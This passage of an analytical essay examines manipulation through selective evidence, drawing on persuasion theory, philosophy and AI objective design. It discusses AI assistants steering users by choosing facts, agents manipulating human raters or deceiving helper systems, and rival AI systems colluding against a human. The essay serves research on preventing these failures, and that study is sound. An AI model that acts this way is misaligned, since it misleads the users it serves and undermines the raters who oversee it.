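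*Is Rational Manipulation Permissible?* (Breakey, 2023) is mainly about the doctor's conduct. Breakey calls it "rational manipulation" when a persuader who sincerely believes a conclusion deliberately omits a true fact for fear that it would mislead the listener, and the listener has no compelling reason to expect the omission. Breakey thinks this is normally wrong, even when the conclusion is correct, because the listener hasn't agreed to it and the persuader has taken over a judgement that was the listener's to make.

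There are practical objections too. The patient may come across the news report next week and stop trusting both the vaccine and the doctor. The doctor also loses the chance to find out that he is the one who is mistaken. Breakey notes that people who interfere with other people's beliefs have the same biases as everyone else, including a tendency to overrate their own judgement.

The condition about expectations explains why one-sidedness is sometimes acceptable. Courts tell jurors that rules of evidence keep certain information from them, and shoppers know that salespeople are there to sell. Someone who expects to hear one side can discount it, look elsewhere or walk away. A doctor's position is more ambiguous because patients expect him to stick to medical science, but informed consent also requires him to tell them what they would consider relevant. Breakey describes a similar ambiguity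 when someone buys a car from a close friend, who may be acting as a salesman or as a friend. An AI shopping assistant that presents itself as a helper but is rewarded for sales puts its users in much the same position as that buyer.

Even if the vaccine patient's doctor manipulates her, he may not be acting wrongly. Gorin describes a doctor who uses a framing effect to help a severely depressed patient make a decision that fits her own considered judgements. He calls this manipulation but doesn't think it is wrong at all, because her depression has made her less responsive to reasons and the doctor is helping her do what she has good reason to do. The vaccine patient isn't ill in this way, so her doctor would need a different justification.

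### Rational persuasion that is still wrong

Mitchell and Douglas (2024), in *Wrongful Rational Persuasion Online*, start from a strict description of rational persuasion and don't try to define manipulation. In rational persuasion, one person gets another to adopt an attitude only by giving her reasons, she adopts it because she recognises those reasons, and the persuader intends all of this. Each reason must be a fact that really counts in favour of the attitude, and he must state it openly.

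They then list five features that make influence wrong unless something more important outweighs them:

- It interferes with the person's autonomy.
- It induces her to make a mistake.
- It treats her as less than a moral or rational equal.
- It harms her.
- It comes from someone who lacks the standing to influence her in that way.

Mitchell and Douglas assume that each of these features makes influence wrong and don't argue for it at length. They argue that persuasion can fit the strict description and still have one or more of the features. They claim only that giving reasons isn't enough to make such persuasion right.

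Their clearest example involves only true statements. Daphne has seen that the shop round the corner is unexpectedly closed, but she wants Charles to think it is open. She tells him that it normally opens at this time, that the sign in its window gives these opening hours, and that none of the regular customers he has met today mentioned a closure. Charles concludes that the shop is open and walks there for nothing. This is paltering, which Costello and colleagues also observed when they told a language model to promote conspiracy theories with accurate arguments.

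A second example is a politician who talks about jobs in a conservative district and gay rights at a gay and lesbian rally, but never mentions at either event the policies that would cost him votes there. Mills had defended such a speaker by arguing that nobody can cover every issue. Mitchell and Douglas reply that lack of time doesn't fully explain his omissions. His audience expects him to raise whatever matters most to them, so his silence on a subject suggests that he has nothing important to say about it. They add that precise targeting makes such tailoring easier online. An assistant can go further by choosing facts for each user separately, so that nobody else sees what that user missed.

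The last kind of example concerns standing. Suppose a woman has just discovered an unplanned pregnancy, and an acquaintance immediately presses excellent arguments for one option on her. It isn't the acquaintance's place to offer them uninvited, and they may stop her from thinking the matter through for herself.

When we apply the list to the three test cases, we find a strong complaint against the seller. He leads the customer into a mistake that costs her money, and he treats her as someone to exploit. The complaint against the doctor concerns autonomy and respect, since his patient makes no mistake and comes to no harm. It is harder to find a feature that clearly fits the prosecutor. The judge's beliefs are accurate, she makes the decision herself, and his office gives him the standing to present a case. He arguably disrespects her by using her reasoning as a tool for getting convictions.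 Whether he also harms her depends on what we compare her situation with.

### Definitions for AI systems

The same comparison arises in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, by Carroll, Chan and colleagues, which proposes four dimensions of manipulation (incentives, intent, covertness and harm) instead of a single definition.

The incentives are the ones that Everitt and colleagues' graphical test detects. A system has intent if we can understand it as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects some objective, whether or not it is conscious. The intent condition separates systematic influence from accidents, such as a harmful message that a system produces once while trying actions at random. Covertness is the degree to which the person doesn't know how the system is trying to change her. For harm, the paper discusses a definition by Richens and colleagues, under which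 an action harms a person if she would have been better off overall without it.

On this account, telling someone the truth can still be manipulation. In the paper's example, someone who wants to keep a traveller off a plane can tell her about recent crashes that really happened. A path-specific objective that keeps the evidence path would leave an AI system with an incentive to do this, and a system that planned its messages could also intend to do it.

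Carroll and colleagues suggest that a person who knows about the influence and meaningfully assents to it is being persuaded, while one who knows but doesn't assent is being coerced. The judge doesn't fit either description well. She knows that the prosecutor slanted the investigation and never agreed to it, but nobody has taken away any of her options. Influence can be open without the person consenting to it, and the theory of Bayesian persuasion assumes only that the receiver knows the rule.

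### The prosecutor's defence

The prosecutor has a good defense. The judge knows what he wants and how he investigates. Every result is real, she draws the right conclusion from it, and she gives the verdict she thinks best. She gets 70 verdicts in 100 right, as many as she would with no evidence, so she has no reason to refuse to listen. The prosecutor has produced new information and kept the benefit for himself. A craftsman who charges the most a customer will pay does much the same, and we don't usually say that he wrongs the customer. The 30 innocent people she convicts have a serious complaint, but it doesn't show that anyone manipulated her.

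His defender can add that every sender has to select, because nobody can mention everything. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers a similar defence of framing effects with an example. Passengers in a crowded subway car can't help bumping into each other, but this doesn't excuse a man who deliberately bumps a job rival out of the door as it closes. Similarly, having to leave something out doesn't justify choosing what to leave out for its effect on the listener.

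A more direct reply is that the judge's results should be compared with what the prosecutor could have told her, not with silence. A fully informative investigation would have let her get all 100 verdicts right, 30 more than under the investigation he chose. In Kamenica and Gentzkow's model, the fully informative investigation would have cost him no more, and he rejected it only because it would produce fewer convictions.

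Even the claim that the judge is no worse off than if the prosecutor had stayed silent assumes that she would then have had no evidence. Suppose she would instead have appointed an independent investigator who identifies both guilty and innocent defendants correctly 90 percent of the time. She would have got 90 of 100 verdicts right, 20 more than she gets by relying on the prosecutor. Users are often in this position, because someone who asks an assistant about a product may not search for herself.

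*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* finds the same problem with recommender systems. To measure whether a recommender has harmed its users, we need to know what they would have been like without it. But "without it" could mean random posts, the newest posts first, a competitor's recommender or no platform at all. Comparing users with how they were at the start doesn't help, since people change anyway, often for the better. Choosing any baseline requires judging which changes are acceptable.

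The case for comparing the receiver's position with fuller information is stronger when the sender already has that information. The seller who hides every certificate that would have made the buyer refuse leaves her no better off than if certificates didn't exist. He doesn't need to investigate anything, because he already has the certificate that would have prevented a bad purchase, and he would lose only the sale by showing it. The prosecutor would have had to design a different investigation, and it is less obvious that someone owes another person the effort of finding things out.

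The sender's duties also depend on his role. A public prosecutor has duties to justice that a private litigant may not have, and a doctor owes a patient more than a car dealer owes a customer. No role requires the sender to tell the receiver everything. Breakey's limits suggest a workable standard, under which he should disclose facts that he knows, has time to mention and expects her to find relevant. He doesn't have to search his memory for objections or give every point equal prominence.

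Some philosophers would say that the word "manipulation" adds nothing here. Sophie Gibert argues, in a paper that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises, that manipulation is wrong only when it violates some independent right. On her view, we should just ask whether the judge had a right to the better investigation. We can use the theory of persuasion to calculate how many verdicts the judge gets right with each investigation, but not to decide which investigation the prosecutor owes her.

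### What the verdicts mean for the evidence path

The table gives the most natural verdict on each case.

| Test | Prosecutor with a known rule | Seller who hides seven trials | Doctor who omits a report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subverts her reasoning | No | Yes, in the broader sense | No |
| Fails to track reasons | Probably | Yes | No |
| Influences her covertly | No | Yes | Yes |
| Leaves her worse off than silence | No | Yes | No |
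| Leaves her worse off than full information | Yes | Yes | No |

The accounts agree about the seller, because he leaves the customer worse off even compared with the baseline most favourable to him, in which he shows her no evidence.

They disagree about the doctor, but not because of the baseline. His patient is better off than if he had told her nothing, or if he had mentioned the report and she had misread it. If he had mentioned it and successfully explained why it didn't matter, she would have made the same choice. The only objection is that he secretly made a decision for her, and calculating her welfare can't settle whether that is wrong.

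Whether the prosecutor did wrong depends largely on the baseline. If we compare the judge's position with what it would have been had he said nothing, and think openness is enough, he used an advantage and wronged no one. But if he owed her the information he could easily have given her, he deprived her of it. On Gorin's account, he can also be criticized whether or not he harmed her, because he shaped the evidence according to its effect on her rather than how much she would learn from it about guilt.

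All three senders persuade through evidence alone, so a designer who labels the evidence path legitimate approves the seller along with the prosecutor and the doctor, unless she defines the customer's correct conclusion as one that allows for the hidden trials. The cases differ in what the receiver knows about the selection, why the sender chose those facts and what else he could have told her. A causal diagram could include some of these differences, but labelling one path legitimate doesn't account for them. The default action in a path-specific objective fixes which biases the objective attributes to the user when scoring a message. It doesn't supply the missing baseline, which is what the assistant ought to have told her.

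The best defence of influence through evidence is the one that applies to the prosecutor, and it requires the receiver to know the sender's rule. Users of AI assistants usually don't know it. In Salvi and colleagues' study, shoppers who weren't warned were poor at telling which books the chatbot was promoting. An assistant like that is closer to the seller who hides seven trials than to the prosecutor. Training it to use only the evidence path would stop it from gaining by flattery or pressure. But before calling the remaining influence legitimate, its designer would also have to look at how it chooses its facts and what its users know about that choice.

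## Changes to the objective and to the setting that limit steering

An assistant that gains nothing from flattery or pressure can still gain by choosing which facts a user sees. A designer can respond by changing either the objective or the setting in which the user gets her facts.

The customer who took three successes out of ten trials at face value is a useful test case for several remedies. She gains $20 if she buys a good product and loses $30 if she buys a bad one.

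### Holding the selection of evidence at a default

The designer can treat the selection of evidence as what Farquhar and colleagues call delicate state, because a reward for fair selection is hard to write and a slanted selection can easily do harm. The objective then scores each message as if a default rule had picked the user's evidence, so the assistant can't raise its score by picking different facts.

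This removes the incentive to inform along with the incentive to steer, as cutting the arrow from the assistant's choice to the evidence does. The developer therefore needs something besides the reward to make the assistant follow the default. She could have a separate program pick the facts and let the assistant explain them.

The customer's results then depend on which rule the developer picks:

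| What the customer sees | Her gain per 100 products |
|---|---|
| Three successes, whenever the seller has them | −$261 |
| Nothing | $0 |
| Three trials picked at random | $120 |
| All ten trials | $384 |

If the trials are picked at random, her neglect of selection is harmless, because her reasoning is correct when the choice of trials doesn't depend on their results. She then sees three successes for only 14 products in 100 instead of 91, and those 14 are much better than average.

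Random picking suits trials because they are interchangeable. Facts about a furnace, such as its price, noise level and repair record, are not, and three picked at random might tell the customer nothing she needs, so someone has to decide which facts matter. If the developer uses the manufacturer's leaflet as the default, the manufacturer decides. If the default is whatever interested the user before, the evidence may become increasingly one-sided without anyone gaining from it. Ward and colleagues say that path-specific objectives don't solve this last problem, which they call an echo chamber or filter bubble.

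### Rewarding accurate beliefs

A developer who wants to keep the incentive to inform can reward the assistant for the accuracy of the user's beliefs instead of for what she does. A standard measure is the quadratic score. In the trial, let θ be 1 if the defendant is guilty and 0 if he is innocent, and let q be the probability of guilt that the judge states after seeing the evidence. The agent's reward is

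1 − (q − θ)².

Suppose the judge updates correctly and states her posterior μ. The defendant is guilty with probability μ, so the expected reward is

1 − [μ(1 − μ)² + (1 − μ)μ²] = 1 − μ(1 − μ).

This equals 1 when she is certain of guilt or innocence and falls to 0.75 when she thinks the two are equally likely. It is convex in her belief, so by Kamenica and Gentzkow's result the agent does best by revealing everything.

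| Investigation | Average reward for accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 0.79 |
| The prosecutor's | 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0.75 = 0.85 |
| Fully informative | 1.00 |

The result doesn't depend on commitment. If an agent already knows the evidence and assigns probability p to guilt, while the judge assigns probability q, the agent's expected loss is (q − p)² + p(1 − p). This is smallest when q = p, so the agent wants the judge to share its belief, which it can achieve by telling her everything it knows.

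However, a company may want to keep its other reward. Suppose the agent earns 1 for each conviction plus λ times the quadratic score. It then earns 0.6 + 0.85λ on average from the prosecutor's investigation and 0.3 + λ from the fully informative one, so it chooses full information only if λ is above 2. No other investigation beats both. With λ at 1.9, the agent would still run exactly the prosecutor's investigation, and the reward for accuracy would have no effect on its choice. If the judge convicts at a threshold t above her prior, λ has to exceed 1/t, so the weight on accuracy must be larger for people who are easier to persuade.

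Accuracy is also hard to measure, because the developer has to find out what the user believes and, eventually, what was true. Courts, for example, rarely learn for certain whether a defendant was guilty. If a human rater decides what was true, the agent can raise its score by influencing the rater. Ward and colleagues discuss giving the rater a second AI system as a helper, but they note that the agent would still have an incentive to manipulate the rater and would also have an incentive to deceive the helper.

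Someone also has to choose which questions the score covers. If it covers only whether the defendant struck the victim, the agent gets no reward for evidence that he acted in self-defence. If the agent is also rewarded for convictions, it has a reason to leave that evidence out. Evidence on one question sometimes answers another, as in the correlated example of Yachbes and Tardos, but the agent has no reason to make sure that it does.

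When the receiver neglects selection, a reward for accuracy can even favour unrepresentative evidence. Suppose a good product happened to succeed in only four of its ten trials, and the assistant knows it is good from technical data that the customer couldn't follow. If the customer sees all ten trials, she puts the probability that the product is good at 0.31, and the assistant scores 0.52. If the assistant hides the six failures and shows her only the four successes, she puts it at 0.84, and the assistant scores 0.97. She makes the right purchase, but for a bad reason, like the patient whose doctor left out the news report. If the assistant were wrong about the product, she would have no way to notice.

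### Requiring full disclosure

A law could instead require the assistant to show everything it found. This would work well if the customer had ten trials to read. If she had hundreds of facts to read, she would read only some of them, and someone would still decide which ones came first.

Guo and Spiess (2026) study this problem in *Algorithmic Feature Highlighting for Human–AI Decision-Making*. In their model, an algorithm sees every feature of a case and highlights a limited number for a person who can't read them all. It can highlight only real values. Sophisticated readers allow for the selection and naive ones don't, as in Farina and colleagues' account of the urn experiment. The designer and the reader want the same thing, so any difficulty arises without a conflict of interest.

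In one of their examples, a case has two features. The first is 0 or 1, the second is 0 or some large odd number (say 9), and the four combinations are equally likely. The algorithm can show only one feature. Suppose it shows the first when the two add up to an odd number and the second otherwise. A sophisticated reader who sees that the first feature is 1 knows that the second must be 0, and she can work out both features in the other three cases too. When a naive reader sees the first feature, she guesses 4.5 for the second and is always off by 4.5. Her average squared error over the four combinations is 10.25, compared with 0.25 if the algorithm always showed the second feature.

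The best rule for one kind of reader can therefore be very bad for the other. Guo and Spiess also prove that finding the best rule for sophisticated readers is NP-hard, so no known method is fast on all large cases. This holds even if every feature is a yes-or-no fact and the algorithm highlights only one. For naive readers, the problem is manageable if the algorithm highlights few features.

They tested highlighting on survey data about 1,521 homes in the Minneapolis–St. Paul area. A simulated naive reader had to estimate each home's features and its price, but the algorithm was not allowed to show the price. The table gives the reader's error, scaled so that it is 1 when the reader sees nothing.

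| Features shown | Same features for every home | Features picked for each home |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.76 | 0.39 |
| 3 | 0.58 | 0.25 |
| 10 | 0.39 | 0.16 |
| All 43 | 0.24 | 0.24 |

Ten well-chosen features left her with a smaller error than all 43. Guo and Spiess explain that features only weakly related to the price can add noise to her estimate. But the algorithm also had each home's price when it picked the features. If a home was cheap for its size, the algorithm could bring her estimate closer to the price by showing the home's faults and leaving out its size. With all 43 features, an error of 0.24 remains because they don't fully determine the price. Her error could only fall below that if she was learning about the price from the selection itself, without realising it.

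This is the same effect as hiding the six failed trials, but here it helps the reader because the designer wants her to be right. A seller could use the same method to find the ten true features that make a home look most expensive, and list the other 33 further down the page. Guo and Spiess acknowledge that a designer with different aims could deceive people this way.

A regulator might prefer a simple rule that anyone can check, such as highlighting a product's most unusual features. Guo and Spiess prove that this rule is best for naive readers when the features are independent yes-or-no facts. On the housing data, however, it had an error of 0.46 for ten features, compared with 0.39 for a rule that shows the same features for every home.

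Teaching readers to allow for selection might not help much either. With three features picked for each home, the sophisticated reader had an error of 0.26 on the real homes, slightly worse than the naive reader's 0.25. That reader's correction for selection relied on a statistical model that fits real homes only roughly. All these readers were simulated, so the study doesn't show how people would do.

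Even if the user never reads most of the record, full disclosure still lets somebody else read it and tell her what the assistant left out of its summary.

### Adding rival senders

Suppose a competitor of the seller has the same ten trials and shows the customer three failures whenever there are at least three. She still takes everything at face value. When each side shows her three trials, the successes and failures cancel out and she doesn't buy. She buys only if at least eight trials succeeded, because the competitor then has too few failures to show. She gains $149 per 100 products instead of losing $261. She would gain more by seeing all ten trials, but the competitor protects her without her having to understand selection.

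Paul Milgrom and John Roberts studied such cases in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (1986). They found that a decision-maker needs less sophistication and less prior knowledge to reach the right decision if the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed. If they aren't, competition between the parties is generally not enough to protect an unsophisticated decision-maker.

Competition can also change which evidence the parties produce. Suppose there is also a defence lawyer who wants acquittals, and each lawyer can investigate any case that the other has left in doubt. If the judge thinks the probability of guilt is at least 0.5 but below 1, she will convict, and the defence lawyer gains by revealing the truth because some of these defendants are innocent. If she thinks it is above 0 but below 0.5, she will acquit, and the prosecutor gains by revealing the truth because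 some are guilty. One of the lawyers therefore always has a reason to keep investigating until the judge is certain, so she gets all 100 verdicts right.

Yachbes and Tardos summarise a more general 2017 result by Gentzkow and Kamenica, which gives conditions under which competing senders reveal at least as much as colluding ones. In that model, each sender can relate its signal to the others' in any way, as the two lawyers do when they investigate each other's doubtful cases.

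Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, extend the idea to companies whose AI models talk with a user. Each company commits to a rule for how its model will respond, and the user, who knows the rules, makes the best use of the models. The main condition is that the user's utility lies near the convex hull of the companies' utilities, in the sense that some weighted average of theirs, plus a constant, stays within ε of hers for every action and state.

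Their example is a doctor who consults models built by rival drug companies. Each model's objective favors better treatments but also its own company's drugs. Averaging the objectives cancels out the preferences for particular drugs and leaves the doctor's own aim.

Under this condition, in any equilibrium the user does at most 2ε worse than she would with a single perfectly aligned model. This is because in equilibrium, no company gains by switching to the rule that a perfectly aligned model would follow. The switch therefore can't raise the average of the companies' utilities, weighted as before. The user's utility is within ε of that average both before and after the switch, so the switch can raise hers by at most 2ε.

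This argument assumes that it makes no difference which company switches. That is true if a perfectly aligned model could show the user her best action. It is also true if she evaluates all the models first and then uses only the best one. In that second case, the guarantee holds regardless of how much an aligned model could teach her.

The guarantee fails when the companies share a bias. Suppose the judge hears two prosecutors. Any average of their utilities gives the same value to convicting a guilty person and an innocent one, but her utility is 1 in the first case and 0 in the second, so ε is at least 0.5. The theorem's lower bound on her utility is then at most 1 − 2 × 0.5, which is 0. Rival furnace sellers also share a bias. They will criticise each other's furnaces, but none of them gains by telling a customer that her old furnace will last another ten years.

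The condition is sufficient for full disclosure but not necessary. A prosecutor and a defence lawyer who care only about the verdict do not meet it either, yet they reveal everything.

Collina and colleagues tested whether AI models differ enough to meet the condition. They had GPT-4.1 mini rate ethical scenarios and films using 100 variations of a prompt. The best weighted combination of the 100 sets of ratings had 52 percent less error than the best single set for the scenarios, and over 70 percent less for the films. On real survey questions, combinations of nine language models also matched individual people's opinions better than any one model did.

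For films, a simple average of the sets did worse than the best single set, which suggests a shared bias. If the 100 sets' errors had been independent and centred on the right answer, averaging would have removed almost all the error. This doesn't refute the condition, because the theorem needs only that suitable weights exist, not that anyone knows them. But one reason to expect the condition to hold is that companies' failed attempts at alignment might err in random directions, and these errors weren't random in that way. Varying a prompt to one model also can't show how differently competing companies' models would err.

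The companies must also take each other into account. In another example by Collina and colleagues, two-thirds of defendants are guilty, and a prosecutor and a defence lawyer each design their evidence as if the other didn't exist. The prosecutor reveals nothing, because the judge would convict anyway. The defence lawyer designs an investigation that returns "innocent" for every innocent defendant and half of the guilty ones. The judge hears both sides but gets only two-thirds of verdicts right, the same as with no evidence, even though the lawyers' utilities meet the condition exactly. A user who consults two chatbots could be in the same position if neither company trained its model with the other in mind.

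Rivals that take each other into account might collude. Ward and colleagues consider a helper system that criticises another system's work, and warn that the two might jointly manipulate the human if both would benefit. Under some theories of rational decision, this could happen even if each system cared only about the present exchange, because the helper could treat its own way of deciding as shaping how the other system learns to behave.

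It is also unclear whether real companies would reach an equilibrium. Hossain, Wang and colleagues (2024) prove in *Multi-Sender Persuasion* that computing one sender's best response to the others is NP-hard and that finding an equilibrium is PPAD-hard, so neither problem has a fast general method unless most experts are wrong about such problems. They looked for local equilibria, in which no sender gains by changing its signal slightly. Some of those they found were better than full disclosure for at least one sender and worse for none. Companies that adjust their models gradually might therefore settle on an outcome that the theorem doesn't cover. In simulations by Collina and colleagues, the user did better as more senders joined, and adding a second sender usually helped a lot, but these games had at most six senders and only a few states.

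### Letting the receiver choose the questions

A user with only one assistant can still improve her position by choosing what to check. Haghtalab and colleagues describe a 2004 model by Jacob Glazer and Ariel Rubinstein in which a sender makes claims about several features of a case, and the receiver can check one of them before accepting or refusing.

Suppose a product has gone through three safety tests, each equally likely to be a pass or a fail. The customer wants to buy the product only if it passed at least two. The seller knows all the results and wants her to buy regardless of them. The customer has time to look at only one result.

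| How she uses her one check | Right decisions out of 16 |
|---|---|
| No check | 8 |
| The seller picks the result she sees | 10 |
| She picks a result at random | 12 |
| The seller names two passes and she checks one of them at random | 13 |

If the seller chooses which result to show, he shows her a pass whenever he has one, which is seven times in eight. She buys each time, although in three of those seven cases the product passed only one test. If he has to name two passes, a seller with only one must include a false claim, and she catches him half the time by checking one claim at random. The check has to be random because if he knew which claim she would check, he would need only that one to be true. *Algorithmic Persuasion with Evidence* notes that in Glazer and Rubinstein's model the receiver's best rule may have to be random.

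The customer doesn't need to promise anything in advance. If the result she checks is a pass, the probability that the product passed at least two tests is 8/11, so she wants to buy. If it is a fail, she knows the seller lied and wants to refuse. As long as a seller with one pass doesn't give away which of his two claims is false, she has no reason to prefer checking one over the other. This agrees with Glazer and Rubinstein's general finding, as Haghtalab and colleagues report it, that a receiver in this position gains nothing from committing to a rule.

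A user could do the same with an AI assistant by asking for claims and checking one at random against the original source. The claims must be precise enough for a check to prove them wrong, and she must be willing to reject the whole recommendation if one fails. She also has to know which features matter. The judge in Galperti's example thought some amounts of damage were impossible, so he wouldn't have asked about them.

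### Committing to a decision rule

*Bayesian Persuasion without Commitment* (2025) lists several later papers that extend Glazer and Rubinstein's finding to other cases where the sender already holds verifiable evidence. The receiver has more to gain from committing when the sender decides which evidence to produce. Removing the sender's commitment doesn't reliably limit steering, because the same paper shows that a sender who privately chooses which tests to run, and then which results to disclose, can sometimes gain as much as one who commits in advance.

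Suppose the judge announces that she will acquit everyone unless the investigation is fully informative. The prosecutor gets 30 convictions per 100 defendants if he complies and none if he doesn't, so he complies, and she gets every verdict right.

*Managing Persuasion Robustly* (Bergemann, Gan and Li, 2023) studies rules of this kind and finds that they depend heavily on knowing what the sender can do. If the best available test were right only 90 percent of the time, the judge would have to acquit everyone to carry out her threat, and would get 70 verdicts right when she could have got 90. She would also be tempted to break her word, like the voters who resolve to reject any proposal without a fully informative test.

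Bergemann and colleagues therefore ask how a receiver should commit when she knows neither how biased the sender is nor what evidence it can produce. They assume that the sender's utility is the receiver's utility plus a bias that depends only on her action. The bias can be of any size and favour any action. Their answer is a quota, which fixes in advance how often the receiver will take each action, so that the evidence affects only which cases get which action. In one of their examples, a chief executive decides to dismiss 10 percent of a division's staff regardless of the manager's evaluations. The manager can no longer affect how many people stay, so the best he can do is identify the right people to keep.

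Suppose the judge commits to convicting exactly 30 of every 100 defendants. The prosecutor can't change that number, so if he cares at all about correct verdicts, he runs the fully informative investigation. The table compares the quota with judging each case separately, for three kinds of evidence.

| Evidence the judge receives | Correct verdicts, each case judged by itself | Correct verdicts, quota of 30 |
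|---|---|---|
| None | 70 | 58 |
| The prosecutor's original investigation | 70 | 70 |
| Fully informative | 100 | 100 |

The quota helps the judge by giving the prosecutor a reason to produce better evidence, not by improving how the judge uses any given evidence. If the judge decides each case separately, a strongly biased prosecutor is free to choose the investigation in the second row, which results in 30 fewer correct verdicts. Bergemann and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, a receiver who simply responds to the evidence as it comes loses the entire value of full information.

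But if no good evidence exists, the quota makes her convict people almost at random. A smaller quota would reduce this risk but make her acquit some people she knew to be guilty. With a quota of 20, she would get 62 verdicts right with no evidence and 90 with full information. The best quota balances the two kinds of error, so it doesn't have to match the true share of guilty defendants.

A quota alone gives an agent that cares only about convictions no reason to reveal everything, because every investigation then earns it the same reward. If the developer also rewards accuracy, any positive weight on it is enough for full disclosure, because the agent can't change the number of convictions. Without a quota, that weight had to be more than twice the weight of a conviction.

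Quotas suit a company that buys thousands of products better than a person who buys one furnace. The quota also has to cover every choice the assistant is biased about. If a company fixes only how many furnaces it will buy, the assistant still has a reason to favour one brand. And the assistant has to be trained under the quota, because adopting one later doesn't change how the assistant has learned to choose its evidence.
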